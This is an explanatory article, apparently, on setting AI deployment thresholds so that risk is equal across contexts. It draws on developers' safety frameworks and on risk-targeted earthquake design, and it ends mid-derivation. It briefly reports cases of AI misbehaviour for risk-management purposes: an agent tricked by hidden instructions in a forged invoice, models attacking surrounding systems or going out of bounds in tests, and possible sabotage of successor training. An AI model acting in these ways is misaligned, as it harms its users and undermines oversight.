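# Setting AI deployment thresholds so that risk is equal across deployment contexts

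## What is a uniform-risk deployment threshold?

A deployment threshold for an artificial intelligence (AI) system limits how capable the system may be, or how weak its safeguards may be, for a given use. A uniform-risk threshold varies by use so that the probability of a serious failure is the same in each. With a single limit for all uses, that probability would usually differ between them.

A developer might offer the same model in three settings. Anyone with an account can use it as a public chatbot. A company runs it as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, with log-ins to email, customer records and payments. A few hundred vetted security researchers use it to find flaws in software, with many of the public version's refusals turned off. A limit on the model's underlying ability treats these settings alike because that ability is the same in all three, but the dangers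 differ. The chatbot is open to many strangers, some of whom want help with a crime. The agent can do damage that nobody asked for, such as paying a forged invoice. The research tool writes working attack code on request, and a thief with a stolen log-in would have the same access as the researchers.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a similar, real arrangement. General users get the model GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. Approved defenders, on the Daybreak Blue tier, get the same model without that screening. Approved researchers, on the Daybreak Red tier, get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to do more attack-related work and refuse less of it. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a log-in check, Sol completed 1.5% for general users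 and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Yet OpenAI rated both models "High" for cyber capability, one step below "Critical". A rule that allowed anything below Critical would therefore have allowed all three offerings.

These percentages measure willingness to answer, not harm. OpenAI also surrounds the permissive versions with identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations, and it required hardware security keys for individual accounts from September 2026. The percentages therefore don't show which offering carries the most risk, but they do show that the capability rating can't determine this. OpenAI says that models with reduced safeguards carry risks beyond those of standard use. It followed the same pattern with its next model, Astra, and Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get that model's most advanced cyber capabilities. *Toward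 Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the same capability may pose a manageable risk in one context and an intolerable one in another, depending on the available mitigations and current threats.

### The basic terms

A *deployment context* is a setting of use, defined by who uses the system, for what, with which tools and access, and under which safeguards. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines it more briefly as the intended use case within a specific deployment environment. The word "intended" is a weakness because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues, people who manage these risks must look beyond intended uses to foreseeable misuse. A chatbot's context therefore includes the people who will try to trick it. Developers already sort their products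 by some of these factors. For example, the table of access levels in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the safeguard changes and intended uses for each level.

A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability at which a developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or halt. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Both limits leave engineers free to choose any aircraft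 or reactor design that meets them.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capability is easier to test than risk. They also call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many malicious people can use a model, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Several of those factors change when a developer deploys the same model in a different context.

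Four further words keep the parts of a risk separate. Suppose that a company's agent reads incoming mail and pays invoices.

- The *hazard* is the challenge that could start a failure, here a forged invoice with instructions to the agent hidden in its text.
- *Exposure* is how often, and from how many sources, such challenges can reach the system. An inbox open to the whole internet will receive more forgeries than one that accepts mail only from known suppliers.
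- *Safeguards* are whatever stands between the challenge and the harm, such as a rule that a person approves every payment above $1,000.
- The *consequence* is how much harm follows once everything else has failed. The company might lose a day's petty cash or the month's payroll.

This list does not include capability separately because capability affects risk through the other items, and can raise or lower it. A more capable agent may spot more of the forgeries, but its owner may also trust it with larger sums.

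Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide misuse in a similar way. They multiply the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm each success does. They then scale the harm that AI adds by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model) counts as 1, gated access counts as less than 1, and open weights, which anyone can download, copy and alter, can count as more than 1. This factor combines exposure and safeguards, since identity checks and resistance to tampering both reduce attackers' effective access. Combining them simplifies the arithmetic but hides how much each contributes.

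### A ceiling on capability and a floor under safeguards

The problem of setting a threshold comes in two forms, and each is the mirror image of the other.

When the deployment context is fixed, including its safeguards, the threshold is a *ceiling on capability* for models used there. For example, a hospital might take its staff, software and approval rules as given and need to know which models it can safely connect. Risk usually rises with capability, and the ceiling is the level at which the risk becomes too high.

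In other cases the model already exists, and its developer wants to know how much protection each use requires. The threshold is then a *floor under safeguard strength*. Strength could be measured by how many hours a skilled attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Risk falls as strength rises, so the floor is the lowest strength at which risk is low enough. The public chatbot and the researchers' tool may need different floors even though they use the same model.

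Anterola and colleagues calculate a number that amounts to such a floor. On their central assumptions, public access to a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm from cyberattacks. To keep the added harm below a reference figure of $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They conclude that the same model can be unacceptable as a public service and potentially acceptable under strong enough access controls. The calculation is a useful example of a floor derived from explicit assumptions, but the 1.5% itself deserves little weight. They describe their inputs as illustrative, the exposure factors have no cited source, and the harm estimate is proportional to a figure for worldwide cybercrime damage that is uncertain by a factor of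 about ten.

A ceiling and a floor can also be paired, so that a model that passes a given capability level must have safeguards of at least a given strength. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published safety policies, grades companies on this pairing. It gave one policy 25% on whether its pairs rest on risk modelling. The developer had promised "appropriate" mitigations for models above a critical capability level but gave no reason to think that its pairs would keep the remaining risk within tolerance, which left that risk unknown.

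### Two risk curves

A *risk curve* plots the probability per year of a defined failure in one context against the system's capability. For the floor, safeguard strength replaces capability and the curve slopes downward. A curve's *steepness* is how much the risk changes with each step along the scale.

In an example with invented numbers, two such curves show the yearly probability of a serious failure as capability rises from 0 to 100. The public chatbot's probability doubles with every 10 points of capability, while the company agent's increases tenfold. The curves cross at 60 points, where both contexts have a failure probability of one in 1,000 per year.

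| Capability | Chatbot, yearly risk | Agent, yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 70 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |

A single threshold of 60 would give these two contexts equal risk, but only because their risk curves happen to cross there. A third context would have a different risk at 60 unless its curve passed through the same point. With the threshold at 70, the agent is five times as risky as the chatbot, while at 50 the chatbot is five times as risky as the agent. Which context is more dangerous therefore depends on the threshold, so it doesn't help to pick one and give it a stricter limit everywhere.

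The same chart shows that equal *safety margins* can leave two contexts with unequal risk. A safety margin is the distance between the permitted level and the level at which the system would reach some reference risk. If the reference risk is one in 1,000, which both contexts reach at 60, then a required margin of 10 points gives both a limit of 50. At that limit, the table shows a risk of one in 2,000 for the chatbot and one in 10,000 for the agent.

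### The uniform-risk rule

The alternative starts from the risk and works back to the threshold. Somebody first chooses a *risk target*, written P*, which is the failure probability that every context has to meet. The rule is then:

> For each context, permit the highest capability whose estimated risk is at most P*.

The rule can also work in reverse, setting the minimum safeguards for each context as the weakest ones whose estimated risk is at most P*. Under either form, developers may reduce risk further.

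On the invented chart, a target of one in 100 limits the agent to a capability of 70 and the chatbot to about 93. Many people would expect the agent to have the lower limit, since it can move money. A stricter target of one in 10,000 reverses the order, limiting the agent to 50 and the chatbot to about 27, because the two risk curves cross between these targets.

The rule equalizes risk only if "failure" means something of similar severity in every context. A one-in-10,000 chance of a lost mailbox is a much smaller risk than a one-in-10,000 chance of a regional blackout. The rule also relies on estimated failure probabilities, because the probability of a rare failure can't be measured directly, and an optimistic estimate makes the threshold too high.

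The rule also assumes that risk rises with capability, which may not hold for some kinds of harm. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vetted customers, and rated it Critical, where its predecessor was rated High. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the new model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without deployment safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If such figures hold up outside the company's own tests, the more capable model is less likely to overstep by accident, even though it is more dangerous in a criminal's hands. A risk curve that counted only accidents could then slope downward over part of the capability range. "The highest capability" that meets the target might therefore lie above lower capabilities that miss it, and a simple ceiling would permit those too.

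The idea comes from engineering. American building codes once required engineers to design for a level of ground shaking that had the same small chance of occurring at every site. *Risk-targeted versus current seismic design maps for the conterminous United States* (2007) pointed out that this did not make collapse equally likely everywhere. Spillatura, Vamvatsikos and colleagues (2024) attribute the differences in collapse risk mainly to the shape of each site's hazard curve, which relates the strength of shaking to how often it occurs.

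In AI, the uniform-risk rule is a proposal, not an established practice. The closest procedure is the one Koessler and colleagues recommend: define a risk threshold, model the paths that lead to harm, and find the capabilities at which the risk would pass the threshold. They warn that companies which skip these steps may set their limits at different levels of risk for different abilities, such as persuasion and autonomy. The same concern extends easily to contexts of use, but current thresholds provide little basis for a uniform-risk rule. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that they specify what developers must do as capability rises but leave largely open who downstream may obtain that capability. Jackson and colleagues found that the industry's cyber thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities, and without a probability there is no P* for a context to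 meet. Even with one, Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold should inform but not determine where a capability threshold is set, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

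## How are AI deployment thresholds set today, and do they differ by context?

Anthropic and OpenAI define most of their thresholds by what a model can do, so a model that crosses one has usually crossed it for every use. The companies consider context afterwards, when they choose safeguards for a particular group of users. The main exception is an Anthropic threshold that depends on how much people rely on a system and what it has access to. Neither company publishes a single probability of harm from which it derives its thresholds.

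### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | When a system reaches it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Run classifiers (programs that screen exchanges for dangerous content), control access, look for ways around the safeguards, and protect the model from theft |
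| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely | Report on its abilities and tendencies, on how the company monitors it, and on the overall risk |
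| Automated research | It can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause | Log and analyze all critical development work, test alignment systematically, and have an outsider review the findings |

Both weapons thresholds refer to a hypothetical user. A model crosses the first because of what a person with an undergraduate science degree could do with it, even if Anthropic sold it only to hospitals. The customers' identity matters at the next step, because the planned protections include classifier exemptions for trusted users.

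Anthropic explained the reasoning behind such exemptions in an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to vet each partner for trustworthiness and for how beneficial the intended use was, which it called a "compensating control" for the altered safeguards. This resembles the uniform-risk idea, since the company adds one protection to make up for removing another. But Anthropic didn't say how much risk the vetting removes or how much the exemption adds, so there is no way to check that the two balance.

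The sabotage threshold depends much more directly on context. A model that suggests recipes to the public would not reach it, but the same model might if it reviewed the code used to train its successor. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used heavily inside AI companies, which could interfere with the training of later models or with the evidence about their own safety. It may later apply to systems in government.

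Internal use can call for more scrutiny than public use. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must cover any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company concludes that an internal model could pose sabotage or automated-research risks well beyond those already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against their own staff, including the chief executive, partly because internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products.

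The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all such standards regardless of what its rivals do, because it thinks that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

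Anthropic may also defend a decision partly on *marginal risk*, by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the Risk Report. Allowing the argument makes the risk Anthropic will accept depend partly on its competitors. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when developers measure risk against a shifting baseline, total risk can rise unnoticed. A fixed risk target would prevent that, but it would also bind a company even if its rivals had no such target.

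### OpenAI

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. The older one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires safeguards before deployment at a "High" rating, and during development as well at a "Critical" rating. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It sorts models into three tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI is still working out how to assess a fourth danger, harmful manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to be more useful there than testing beforehand.

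The cyber tiers show how the scheme works:

- A Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public sources do, or assists with known methods of attack.
- At Tier 2, a model removes bottlenecks that stop small organizations from attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- A Tier 3 model with suitable tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI defines Critical in nearly the same words.

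These definitions mention tools only as equipment that somebody could give the model. A Tier 3 model is still Tier 3 when a customer runs it without an internet connection or the ability to execute code. OpenAI takes such differences into account when it chooses safeguards, which it says depend on the model's capability and how it is released. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It doesn't give a number for those levels, so an outsider can't tell whether they are the same for a public chatbot and a restricted research tool.

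OpenAI varies its protections between internal and external use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. When staff start to use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. Once the model is public, the company also has to deal with large-scale misuse.

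Internal development and public release carry different dangers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two ways a model with critical cyber abilities could do severe harm: a malicious person could use it, or it could take unauthorized actions. OpenAI points out that unauthorized actions are also a danger during internal development. A rule that applied only at public release would not cover actions taken before then.

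The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and had made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. This monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. It was still using the framework's Critical threshold when it released its Astra model in September.

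On November 30 OpenAI proposed that leading developers adopt shared thresholds. Each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed the next level of capability, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна). At the initial threshold, it would have to show that it could adequately monitor its systems' behavior. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a statistic for how well a model predicts text. Such thresholds could make developers' rules more alike, but they would still limit the model regardless of its use.

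### Google DeepMind and Meta

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers apply capability thresholds in different ways. They describe Meta's 2025 framework as a set of tripwires. When a model reaches one, the outcome is "do not release" or "stop development", and the framework describes mitigations only in general terms. Anthropic and OpenAI instead use ladders, in which each level of capability requires a specific set of protections. A ladder leaves more room for context than a plain tripwire, which has the same outcome for every use, because a developer can give different users different protections at the same level.

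Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses safety cases for some risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a specific setting. In principle, this suits context-specific thresholds, since a developer could write one case for hospitals and another for the public. But Ziosi and colleagues caution that methods for building AI safety cases are new, and that developers have little guidance on how to use risk analysis results in them.

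*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, compares developers' safety policies. Developers commonly promise to halt if a worrying capability emerges before the right protections are in place, and to test models in ways that don't underestimate their capabilities. These promises are mostly about the model and the timing of tests, and METR stresses that each policy takes its own approach.

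Ziosi and colleagues conclude that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect context, such as who is currently trying to attack whom. This makes it harder for developers to justify a given safeguard or decide how strong it should be. The criticism fits the weapons and cyber thresholds well, but it fits Anthropic's current sabotage threshold less well because that threshold accounts for a system's access and how much people depend on it. But whether a system has "extensive access" or is "highly relied on" is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic doesn't link either condition to a probability of harm.

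### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer should model how each risk could lead to harm, estimate the risk, and compare it with criteria for what is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the developer should add protections and reassess it, halt the deployment, or recall the model. A developer that goes ahead has to give its reasons.

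The Code lets developers express their risk estimates as a label such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. Only the numerical form would let anyone check whether two contexts carry equal risk, because two uses labelled "moderate" could differ tenfold in their yearly chance of disaster.

The Code also requires a safety margin. In Ziosi and colleagues' paraphrase, the margin should account for "potential changes, uncertainties and limitations" in three areas: the model's capabilities, which may grow after its assessment; the tests, which may have missed some capabilities; and the safeguards, which people may bypass or disable.

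This list explains what a margin is for but not how to choose its size, so two companies could consider the same uncertainties and arrive at very different margins. Some of these uncertainties also vary with context. For example, members of the public are probably more likely than vetted hospital staff to attack a model's safeguards. A developer might therefore reasonably keep a larger margin for a public chatbot, though the list doesn't require one.

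Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' thresholds often fail to include the margins that regulatory documents call for. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the Code, OpenAI does say that it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. The one example it gives is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

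### Fixed margins, past and present

Anthropic once used numerical safety margins. Its early policy included a "6x scaling buffer", meant to trigger a warning while a model could still grow about sixfold in scale (roughly, the computing effort behind its training) before reaching the dangerous level. The policy also required new evaluations every three months, which limited how long a model's abilities could change without being checked.

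Neither rule worked quite as planned. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had used the extra time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The problem with the buffer was more serious. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold distance, and it admitted that "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had used observation and rough forecasts instead. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

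Computing effort is only a stand-in for capability. A sixfold increase might make a model slightly better or much better at designing a pathogen, and the value of a buffer is known only if someone can forecast which. The admission shows that the protection provided by a precise margin can be very uncertain, though it doesn't show that all fixed margins fail.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used vaguer language, letting the company deploy a model under its ordinary protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply the next set of protections, called an AI Safety Level, before deploying it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original levels were the protections Anthropic thought necessary to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and that the company had promised to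 pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It now recommends that the industry make strong arguments that risks are low, instead of relying on fixed safety levels. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analyzed. These reports partly replace the old evaluation interval, but nothing directly replaces the numerical buffer.

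In practice, both companies now tend to take precautions when they are unsure whether a model has passed a threshold. Earlier in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already promised at the release of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

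OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1. This kind of precaution in effect makes the company act below the threshold, by a margin that shrinks as its tests improve. That seems sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say how likely a crossing has to be before the company can't rule it out. A 1% cutoff would give a much wider margin than a 20% cutoff.

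OpenAI also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may reveal more later. This helps determine the direction of the correction, but not its size.

### One model with several levels of access

Treatment can vary widely within one rating, as it does for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. As part of the evidence, *Path to Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the component that runs web programs in Chrome. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In other assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took over the computer running it.

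OpenAI reported Astra's V8 results using the access it gives approved defenders, not the public settings. This is a reasonable way to find out how dangerous a model could be. It also means the Critical rating describes an ability that most customers can't fully use.

The company treats at least four groups of users differently:

- A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first.
- Approved defenders on the Daybreak Blue tier were to follow.
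- Ordinary users get a version that refuses such work.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk face a broader range of refusals and more extensive monitoring.

The timing of the release also varied. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. Safeguards differ by product too. If OpenAI's monitoring system pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, whereas the same task stops if it comes through the API.

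OpenAI acknowledged that these restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company expects the safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants.

*Path to Astra* doesn't include a risk calculation that would explain the differences between the groups. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. In tests designed to draw the models into attacking surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, Sol attempted such attacks 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

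These figures compare a new model with an old one, not the public with the testers. They also leave out how often people attack the safeguards and how much harm a successful attack would do. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm, so it may have some of the missing numbers, but in its published case for the release it says only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. As with the earlier Daybreak tiers, the published figures don't show which group's access carries more risk.

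Anthropic makes a similar distinction between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. A calculation justifying the two levels would belong in its Risk Reports, where the company has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its protections. But its policy requires this assessment for each type of threat and for overall risk, not for each group of users, and allows the company to analyze similar models together. Anthropic could therefore comply without showing that the two versions carry equal risk.

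### Is there a common risk target?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI derives its thresholds from a single risk target, and Ziosi and colleagues describe no developer that does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. This is perhaps half of a risk target, because it sets the same severity across contexts but no matching probability. If the framework also set a probability, OpenAI could in principle check whether each of its access tiers meets the same target.

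Anthropic's standard is relative because it depends on whether people will become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Suppose access to a model doubles the risk in two contexts, from one in a million to two in a million in the first and from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 in the second. The second increase is 1,000 times as large in absolute terms, so a common risk target would distinguish between the two contexts, but a relative test might not.

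Developers still choose their own criteria under the EU Code, so this gap remains. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration sets an acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents that companies must meet. They think similar consistency could make AI developers' decisions easier to understand.

They also note that developers tend to judge each type of risk separately and rarely explain how the risks add up. This would be a problem even if every threshold were set at the same probability. An agent exposed to cyber misuse, sabotage and manipulation, each with a yearly risk of one in 10,000, has a total yearly risk of about three in 10,000. A tool exposed to only one of them has a third of that risk, although both systems meet every individual limit.

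## Why does the same safety margin leave some contexts riskier than others?

How much a safety margin reduces risk depends on how steeply risk rises with capability. Keeping a system one unit of capability below a dangerous level might cut the risk by almost two-thirds in a context where risk rises gently, and by 98% where it rises steeply. But errors in measuring capability also matter more in the steeper context, because a small underestimate can hide a large increase in risk. The steeper context can therefore be safer or riskier than the gentler one, depending on the size of the margin and of the error.

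Earthquake engineers met this problem first, and they had better data on it than anyone has for AI.

### Two cities and one design rule

From 1997, the model provisions behind American building codes based the design shaking for most of the country on the level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Engineers call this approach *uniform hazard* because the chance is the same in each place. An earlier version had used a 10% chance, which critics thought too weak for the central and eastern states, where large earthquakes are infrequent. The committee that drew up the new maps judged that a building could withstand at least about 1.5 times the shaking it was designed for, so it set the design values everywhere at two-thirds of the mapped ones.

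In *Risk-targeted versus current seismic design maps for the conterminous United States*, Nicolas Luco and five colleagues compared the collapse risk under this rule at a site in the San Francisco Bay Area and one near Memphis, Tennessee. For a short, stiff building that sways back and forth in 0.2 seconds, the mapped shaking was 1.38g in the Bay Area and 1.29g near Memphis, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Both levels had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, but the probability of collapse over that period was 1.1% in the Bay Area and 0.7% near Memphis. Between some other locations, the probability of collapse differed by almost a factor of four.

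The rule didn't equalize the risk because nobody knows a building's exact strength. If every building collapsed exactly when the shaking passed the mapped value, the chance of collapse would have been 2% at both sites. But two earthquakes of the same nominal strength can shake a building in different patterns, and only one of the patterns may bring it down. Materials and workmanship also vary. Luco and colleagues attribute the uncertainty from this variation largely to a lack of information (*epistemic uncertainty*), which further study could reduce.

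They assumed that a building has a 10% chance of collapsing if it experiences the mapped shaking. Given their estimate of how much building strength varies, the median building can withstand about 2.8 times that shaking, which is why both collapse probabilities are below 2%.

### The risk integral

The calculation combines the site's hazard curve with a *fragility curve*, which gives the probability that the building will collapse at each level of shaking. The fragility curve follows from the range of strengths the building might have. The formula that joins the two curves is the *risk integral*:

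> Yearly probability of collapse = ∫ H(c) f(c) dc

Here H(c), the hazard curve, is the yearly probability of shaking stronger than c, and f(c) is the probability density for a building strength of c. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take one possible strength for the building, such as 1g.
2. Read from the hazard curve the yearly probability of shaking stronger than that.
3. Multiply this by how likely the building is to have that strength.
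4. Do the same for every other possible strength, and add up the results.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the shape of the hazard curve affects the total. Suppose one building in ten collapses at half the mapped shaking and the other nine collapse only at three times the mapped shaking. At both sites, the mapped level has a yearly probability of 4 in 10,000.

| | Steep hazard curve | Gentle hazard curve |
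|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of exceeding half the mapped level | 32 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 |
| Yearly chance of exceeding three times the mapped level | 0.15 in 10,000 | 0.7 in 10,000 |
| Average yearly chance of collapse | 3.3 in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 |

A steeper curve through the same point means that moderate shaking is more common and extreme shaking is rarer. Moderate shaking is enough to bring down the weakest buildings, and they account for most of the risk when the curve is steep. Bradley and Dhakal use the same reasoning in *Error Estimation of Closed-Form Solution for Annual Rate of Structural Collapse* to explain why uncertainty about strength raises the total risk. A wider range of strengths makes collapse more likely in weak shaking and less likely in strong shaking. The increase outweighs the decrease because weak shaking happens much more often.

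Luco and colleagues attribute the difference between the two cities mainly to the shapes of their hazard curves. Hadjian's *Extension of Seismic Zonation Maps for Design at Any Preselected Failure Probability* gives typical curves that fit the direction of this difference. Where earthquakes are frequent, shaking that is ten times rarer is about 1.9 times as strong. Where they are infrequent, it is about 2.1 times as strong, so the curve falls more gently.

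The integral gives a yearly probability P. Luco and colleagues convert this to a 50-year probability with 1 − (1 − P)⁵⁰, which assumes that the years are independent. They admit this is not quite true, but the assumption does not affect the corrected design values, because two sites with equal yearly risk also have equal 50-year risk.

### Design values for a 1% chance of collapse

To equalize the risk, Luco and colleagues reversed the calculation. They chose a target of a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 1 in 5,000 per year, because that was roughly the average under the existing maps in the western states. For each site, they then adjusted the design shaking and recalculated the integral until it equaled 1%.

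| | San Francisco Bay Area | Memphis |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped shaking under the old rule | 1.38g | 1.29g |
| Chance of collapse in 50 years | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Mapped shaking for a 1% target | 1.44g | 1.04g |
| Adjustment factor | 1.04 | 0.81 |

The Bay Area value rose by 4%, while the Memphis value fell by 19%. The new rule therefore made risk more equal partly by letting new buildings in Memphis become more likely to collapse. Equalizing risk lowers a region's risk only if the target is below its old level.

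Changing the assumed spread of building strengths by a quarter in either direction made no significant difference to the maps overall. The other main assumption, a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking, mattered more, and Luco and colleagues used that single estimate for every type of building.

The target soon entered the codes. NEHRP, the federal earthquake program, first included the new maps in its 2009 recommendations, according to its *New “Risk-Targeted” Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012). The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) added them to its 2010 design standard, and the International Building Code followed in 2012. The idea came from a 2005 standard for nuclear plants. For buildings of about two stories, the published values fell by roughly 20% in Memphis and Charleston, South Carolina, and rose by about 20% around Sacramento. Part of these changes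 came from newer earthquake data rather than the new target. *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Design Using Seismic Margins* (Talaat and Coman, 2025) describes how the 2022 edition of the ASCE standard still uses the 1% target.

### A formula for the margin

A computer can evaluate the risk integral for any pair of curves, but the answer doesn't show why one site needs more protection than another. In 1994, Kennedy and Short found a simple formula for hazard curves that are straight lines on logarithmic scales. Hadjian sets out their derivation. The same formula applies to a ceiling on AI capability, with its symbols redefined.

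| Symbol | For a building | For a capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Yearly chance of shaking above the design value | Yearly risk at a chosen reference capability |
| m | Logarithm of the building's median strength divided by the design shaking | Distance between the permitted measured capability and the reference capability |
| k | How fast shaking becomes rarer as it gets stronger | How fast the logarithm of risk rises with capability |
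| σ | Uncertainty about the building's strength | Error in the measured capability |
| P* | Target probability of collapse | Target probability of a serious failure |

If one unit of capability multiplies risk by some factor, the steepness k is the natural logarithm of that factor. In the first section's invented chart, the chatbot's risk doubles with every 10 points of capability. If 10 points is one unit, the chatbot's k is 0.69. The agent's risk grows tenfold over the same 10 points, so its k is 2.30.

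The derivation starts with a system whose true capability is x units above the reference level. Its yearly risk is P₀ × exp(kx). The developer permits systems that measure up to m units below the reference level, but the measurement has an error e, so the true capability of a system at the limit is e − m. The risk is then:

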